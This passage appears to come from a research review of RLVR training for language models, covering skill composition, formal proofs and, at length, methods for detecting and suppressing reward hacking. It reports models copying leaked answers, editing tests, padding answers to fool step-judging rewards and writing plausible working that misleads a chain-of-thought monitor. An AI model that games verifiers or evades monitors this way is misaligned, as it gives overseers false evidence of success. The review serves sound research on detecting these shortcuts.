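*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. The researchers chained together small algebra problems, so that later parts needed earlier answers, and ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. If the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, it improved a lot on the longer ones. If it had seen only single problems, it didn't improve, although it had every skill the chains required.

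The difficulty of the training problems may account for the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues report that even simple combinations were enough for learning to begin, whereas the training problems in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts. A model that has never chained anything may occasionally manage two parts by chance but almost never three, which leaves training with almost no correct answers to reinforce. Easy problems similarly helped learning begin in the experiments with chains of equations.

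Several other studies agree that the training problems should contain combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but that practice on single skills might not be enough for tasks that combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three:

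| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These scores are averages over eight answers. They show that accuracy improved on longer chains, but not that the base models would have failed if given many tries.

A model still needs the basic skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B learned the separate skills through supervised training, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on the hardest kind of unseen problem, compared with 10.5% for a model trained only by supervised learning on worked examples that combined the skills.

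How the skills combine also seems to matter. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they rarely solved problems that needed two at once. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on separate skills for writing programs that simulate moving objects, and for some unseen combinations of those skills, the models fully solved 60–70% of problems. The researchers point out that a program can combine skills by merging pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

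Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had been given in training, as well as tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, such as (a + b) × (c + d), and remained weak on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

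None of these studies found models inventing a wholly different kind of solution. Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* included problems that required one, and scores on those problems stayed near zero. The models were small and the training runs modest, so the results don't set a limit for larger systems.

### Sharpening an ability and taking a shortcut

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR adds little to what a model can already do, which is a separate question from whether it teaches shortcuts. The ProRL model that went from 12% to 96% on graph colouring may have learned nothing new, since its starting model solved the same puzzles with enough tries. But if it now applies a sound method reliably, it isn't using a shortcut. Conversely, a model that learns in training to rewrite its own test file is using a shortcut, even though it may almost never have done this before.

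Researchers test whether an ability is new by counting successes over many tries (pass@k), but they detect shortcuts by changing something irrelevant to the task. Pass@k can't detect shortcuts because it relies on the same verifier as training and counts them as successes.

A fall in pass@k can even be a good sign. On a question with four options, a base model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 99%. If training teaches the model to work through the question, but it makes the same mistake every time, its pass@16 falls to zero even though it has lost only lucky guesses. The loss is real when the base model's rare correct answers came from sound reasoning, especially for someone who has a good checker and can sample many answers.

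### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians who use proof checkers are in that position. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from the ones before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on November 20, 2026. Alpöge found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

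Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The article also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

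The usual shortcuts can't explain a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The model could not have recalled the proof, because nobody had written one, and 17 million lines is too long for a lucky guess. A checker that inspects every step is also unlikely to accept an error. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the conjecture, which people can check by reading a comparatively short text. Current systems can therefore produce long, valid and new arguments. These proofs are evidence against the claim that models trained with RLVR can only imitate or cheat.

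They don't show which stage of training produced the ability. These systems learned from a vast amount of mathematical text before any reinforcement learning, and developers also fine-tune them in other ways. People contributed too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

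The scale of the search makes the question harder to answer. With 10,000 agents and a reliable checker, a step that succeeds once in thousands of tries is good enough, so such a result resembles pass@k more than pass@1. Reinforcement learning might have made the necessary steps possible in practice or only reduced the number of tries needed to find them.

A developer could tell these apart by running the same search with the model from before reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same number of tries. The earlier version would first need enough fine-tuning to write valid Lean and use the same tools. Otherwise it could fail because of the format, as several base models did in the comparisons that exaggerated the gains from RLVR.

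## Detecting shortcuts and training them away

Proof checkers such as Lean leave little room for shortcuts because they check every step, but most training tasks have no such checker. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reliably show which accepted answers are wrong. A detector therefore needs something beyond that record, such as an assumption about how shortcuts work, a changed version of the problem or a second judge.

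### Measuring how early the answer is ready

One such assumption is that a shortcut takes less work than the task. A model can disguise a shortcut with a long chain of thought, but if it had the answer from the start, cutting the working short won't cost it the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. It cuts the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. If $R(c)$ is the average reward after a fraction *c* of the working, the score is the area under the curve:

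$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc$$

Suppose the cuts come at five points and the model gives five answers at each. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| What the model does | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| works out the answer by halfway, then rechecks it | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |

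TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the model's average before reinforcement learning. If that average is 0.35, TRACE flags both the copied answer and the rechecked one, and the second flag is a false alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overthinking can inflate scores, and suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes.

Yu and colleagues also truncate the model's reasoning to measure causal importance, but they track the probability of the model's eventual answer. TRACE tracks the reward, so it also works when many different answers could earn the reward.

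### Four planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on models they had trained on tasks with known loopholes. In mathematics, either the problem's number was also its answer or the verifier accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution, with an instruction not to use it, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

TRACE detected shortcuts better than a monitor, a separate language model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the model that wrote it cheated. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The measure was F1, which is 1 for a detector that flags every shortcut and nothing else. TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher than the monitor's in mathematics and more than 30% higher in code. On answers from one 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked solutions,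 TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in code, compared with about 0.7 and less than 0.1 for the monitor.

The monitor had difficulty detecting shortcuts because the models' working often looked reasonable. In a problem about arranging books on a shelf, a model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but the leaked answer was 48. When the verifier accepted negative numbers, some models worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. The monitor did better when the models had to calculate the answer from the hint, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because they then wrote the calculation down.

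A monitor can also detect more cheating if it sees several attempts at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested this on 517 transcripts covering 54 kinds of cheating. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of cheats when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare them.

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for loopholes. They split a model's answers into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the numbers that gave away the answers. But they had already told it in the prompt that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

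### When effort is misleading

TRACE needs a starting model that doesn't already cheat. If the model copies hints before training, its average score is high, and later cheating doesn't stand out. Memorization probably causes the same problem, since a base model that has memorized an answer can give it before doing any reasoning.

TRACE also requires the shortcut to be easier than the task. o3 had to do a good deal of work before it found the answer stored in a scoring program, so TRACE might not have flagged it. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess the answer before it reasons, and its reasoning then means little even if it isn't exploiting a loophole. One small model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing a chain of thought, so there was nothing for TRACE or the monitor to examine.

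A partly overlapping team got weaker results from TRACE when they compared it with their own method, GRIFT, in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026). GRIFT computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make an answer more likely. It compresses each change into a short list of numbers and sorts the answers into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then inspects 16 answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the shortcuts.

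| F1, approximate | Monitor | TRACE | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| code with a leaked solution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| multiple-choice logic questions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The logic questions contained no planted loophole, so the researchers counted a right answer as a shortcut if GPT-5 judged its reasoning to be unsound. Those scores therefore depend on GPT-5's judgement. GRIFT did worse once shortcuts made up more than 90% of the answers, because its clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. It is therefore most useful early in training, before shortcuts become that common.

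### Changing the problem

For the planted loopholes, both teams used counterfactual tests to decide which answers were shortcuts. They changed the suspected cause and checked whether the answer still passed. For leaked answers, they replaced the right hint with a wrong one. This is stricter than removing the hint, as Wang and colleagues say, but it also measures something slightly different. Suppose a model passes 95% of the time with the right hint, 60% with no hint and 10% with a wrong one. The result with the wrong hint shows that the model depends heavily on hints, but only the result with no hint shows that it can solve most of the problems by itself.

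Comparing success rates over many tries is also less noisy than comparing single answers. If a model's true success rate is 50% on both versions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 20 tries at each, and about 7 with 100.

Different changes expose different shortcuts. Renaming the trains, as in Helff and colleagues' test, exposes an answer that lists names, and marking an answer again with a stricter verifier exposes a gap in the original verifier. A tester can detect recall by changing the numbers or using problems written after the model's training data was collected. Neither change exposes the guess about remainders if the exponents are still multiples of four. New problems from the same source can also leave an old cue or heuristic working.

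Counterfactual tests can therefore catch all four kinds of shortcut, but only if someone suspects the right feature and can change it without making the problem harder. For example, a model that fails when the numbers in a problem are made larger may be making more arithmetic mistakes rather than relying on a shortcut.

### Standards for reporting results

A published gain in accuracy may not reflect better reasoning, even if nobody planted a loophole. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part minimum standard for claiming such gains.

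Researchers should first test the base model and the trained model with the same prompts, sampling settings and number of tries, and plot each model's accuracy against the number of tries. They should also repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds, because the seed and the sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.

Tu and colleagues checked published scores by averaging 32 tries per problem under one set of rules. On the 2024 AIME, Open-RS3-1.5B's score fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%. An NVIDIA model from the ProRL project scored higher than reported on AMC problems, at 85.7% compared with 79.3%. These figures compare two scores for the same trained model, so they show how much the evaluation method matters but not how much of the gain over the base model was real.

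The second part concerns questions that a model declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After training it answers all 100 and gets 36 right, including the same 30. Its overall score has risen from 30% to 36%, but its accuracy on the shared questions, the ones it attempted both times, is still 60%, and its wrong answers have increased from 20 to 64. Tu and colleagues therefore want papers to report refusals, accuracy on shared questions and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their own results on factual questions include:

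| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Among the 14-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning was associated with the same drop in refusals as reinforcement learning, so RLVR is not the only possible cause, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1 refused less often than DeepSeek-V3 but was also more accurate and better calibrated. Still, rewarding only the answer gives a model an incentive to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which audits how models reach correct answers on science benchmarks, conjectures that guessing and then checking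 the guess is a rational policy under such a reward, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. It proposes a controlled training experiment to test this.

The third part is a contamination screen. It combines a search for overlapping text, where the training data is available, with Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test, in which a model completes partial problems. Tu and colleagues added a control with trivia questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of them word for word, while a Llama model completed 19.9%. A general ability to complete questions therefore doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer 58% of truncated MATH-500 problems. The completion test can miss problems that a model has seen in different words, so the standard also requires at least one recent benchmark with no sign of leakage.

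Of these rules, only the contamination screen checks for a shortcut, which is recall. Matched budgets and calibration instead keep extra tries or guesses from being counted as better reasoning. The standard leaves out the random-reward control that *Spurious Rewards* recommends.

### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can look for gaps in a verifier before any model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, a standard software technique that feeds a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray wrote faulty verifiers for arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests to other software). The faults were ordinary, such as accepting the first number anywhere in the text or treating printed output as proof that a program works. A fuzzer then generated many kinds of wrong answers, and Ray compared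 each faulty verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter one.

The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% in tool calls and 56% in code, while the stricter ones accepted none. In arithmetic, first requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Then adding a check for contradictory final answers removed none of the 28, and adding a tighter numerical comparison removed them all. In code, first ignoring printed output cut the number accepted from 55 of 100 to 26, and then adding hidden tests removed the rest.

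When Ray drew arithmetic answers at random from a fixed pool of templates, two queries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all 100. A simple learner that chose among arithmetic templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with the faulty verifier, but only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, its reward and accuracy were both 0.91.

Ray also tested existing tools. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low error rate therefore means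 little unless we also know what share of the answers the verifier could read.

Ray planted the faults in the main experiment and also wrote the stricter verifiers, so their lack of errors there is unsurprising. Ray also did not train a language model. The acceptance rates depend on which wrong answers the fuzzer generates. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage it does in training. A developer could get a more relevant sample by including answers from the model about to be trained. They would need to repeat the test for each new model, since Anthropic's newer models found some loopholes that its older ones missed.

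Fuzzing can catch only gaps in the verifier. It needs a task specification precise enough for someone to write a stricter check, at least for the generated cases.

### Rewarding sound working

A process reward can stop training from rewarding cues, recall and heuristics if the judge recognizes bad reasoning, but a better check of the final answer won't.

Mang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training shortcuts away can improve reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these scores and another on whether the final answer was right. On the 2024 AIME, the copy trained on rubric scores produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 tries for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other copy.

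| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| operations without the necessary checks | 232 | 113 |
| unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer working, which gives more opportunities for small slips.

The rubric seems to help in spotting right answers with flawed working. A general step-judging model had an F1 of 0.38 on this task, compared with 0.69 for the model with rubrics. But Gemini also supplied the scores that the rubric model learned from, so part of the difference may come from a better teacher model. Gemini judged the final solutions too, though human checks found that it didn't favour the rubric-trained model. Of the right answers that the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% still had flawed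 working.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a judge without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became the label for training a smaller judge. With this judge's verdicts as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 43.9% with a reward for right answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. With a judge that gave verdicts without writing out its reasons, it averaged 44.1%, about the same as with the reward for right answers.

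These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the working became sounder. The judge went through the steps but gave one overall verdict as the reward, rather than rewarding each step separately. Random rewards brought no improvement here, although they had greatly helped the same base model in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Rahman and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions in a fixed format, which may have left less for random rewards to bring out.

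### When the judge is the loophole

The models in the *ScalePRM* experiments also exploited the judge by appending an easier problem to the answer or changing the number of steps. One version of the reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. If two of four steps are correct, that share is 0.5, and adding six trivially true steps raises it to 0.8 without fixing the two wrong ones.

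In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the scores of a step-judging model as the reward. They tried two judges. With a judge from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the model's whole answer was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen judge gave each solution the score of its worst step, and a sentence with no mathematics has no mistake to lower that score.

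To find out what the Skywork judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this part of the gain can hardly represent sound mathematics.

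This test was severe because the model could almost never solve these problems, which left the judge little sound work to reward, and nothing checked the final answer. Checking the answer helped in *TRACE* (2026), an unrelated method with the same name as the detector, which scores the structure of an argument. When the structure score was the only reward, the working shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length produced well-organized but irrelevant reasoning, and adding a reward for the right answer mitigated both problems.

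An answer check isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, using an outcome reward and a process reward for similarity to human critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to look for repetition first.

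Process rewards have therefore worked best when the judge had a rubric or wrote out its reasons, and when the model could sometimes solve the problems. None of these experiments varied these conditions one at a time. A judge also has its own verifier gap, which is probably harder to find than one in a short program.

### Training against a detector

Developers can also use a detector's output in training. Wang and colleagues advise caution because they expect a model penalized for high TRACE scores to learn shortcuts that need the whole chain of thought. They didn't test this.

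Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a model against a detector, and the detector kept working. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved programming problems in an environment where it could often edit the tests. The detector reads the model's internal activations while the model writes code. Its training data came from more than 170,000 attempts, most of which GPT-5.4 had judged individually for signs of cheating.

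The labels counted an attempt to cheat as cheating even if it failed. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the detector. Training on all attempts to cheat raised this to between 96% and 99.8%.

With a strong penalty in GRPO, cheats fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The model still produced correct solutions without cheating, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. But the experiment covered one model in one environment, and the researchers knew in advance which kinds of cheating to label. A more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, might still learn to evade the detector.

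### Choosing what the model learns from

A gentler approach is to use the detector to filter training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before the shortcut became dominant, sampled new answers, and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones that a detector classified as sound. The table gives true accuracy for the two tasks with leaked answers and ordinary test accuracy for the logic questions.

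| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning to the end | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| reinforcement learning without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

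In mathematics, stopping early made a much bigger difference than filtering. In code, fine-tuning on examples selected by TRACE or at random made the model worse, probably because too many shortcuts remained in the data. None of the filters worked nearly as well as removing the leaked answers in the first place. Khalifa and colleagues also had success removing cheating examples from the data.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the influence of suspicious training examples instead of removing them. The method gives an example less weight if learning from it wouldn't help on a clean validation set, or if its effect on the parameters comes mostly from the answer and not the reasoning. It also removes parts of the update that look harmful. On test cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy rose from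 19.4% to 87.9%. This is weak evidence that the method would work for RLVR, because the experiments used supervised training, artificial tasks and a model with only 3.2 million parameters. The method also needs 500 clean examples for every 2,000 training examples, and a developer with that many could train on them directly.

Task difficulty also matters. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often just called the existing program it was supposed to replace. When it couldn't write a correct program, answers like these were probably the only ones that earned reward, and GRPO's scaling reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. It still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged, so the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that used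 the existing library's operations.

A curriculum that starts with easier tasks should help for the same reason, unless a heuristic always works on those tasks. The model would solve some of them without a shortcut and could learn from those successes.

### What each method can catch

| Method | Shortcuts it can catch | What it needs besides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | cues and verifier gaps that make the answer available early | written working and a clean starting model |
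| GRIFT | leaked answers, and guesses with unsound working | labels for about 32 answers |
| HACKTRACE | verifier gaps, and other cheats like those in its labels | access to activations and many labelled attempts |
| counterfactual tests | all four kinds | a suspected feature, and a version of the problem without it |
| contamination screen | recall | the text of the test problems, and a recent test for comparison |
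| fuzzing | verifier gaps | a stricter check for the generated answers |
| process reward | cues, recall and heuristics that leave flaws in the working | a reliable judge, preferably with a rubric |
| filtering or reweighting data | whatever the detector catches | a detector or clean examples |
| easier tasks or a stronger base model | shortcuts that spread because the method rarely succeeds | an estimate of how often the model can solve each task |

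Rough heuristics are the hardest shortcuts to catch because they involve no leaked answer or faulty verifier, and a model can take as long to apply one as to apply a sound method. A heuristic can be exposed by a problem on which it fails or by a judge who can see why it is unreliable, but both require someone to know how the task should be done.
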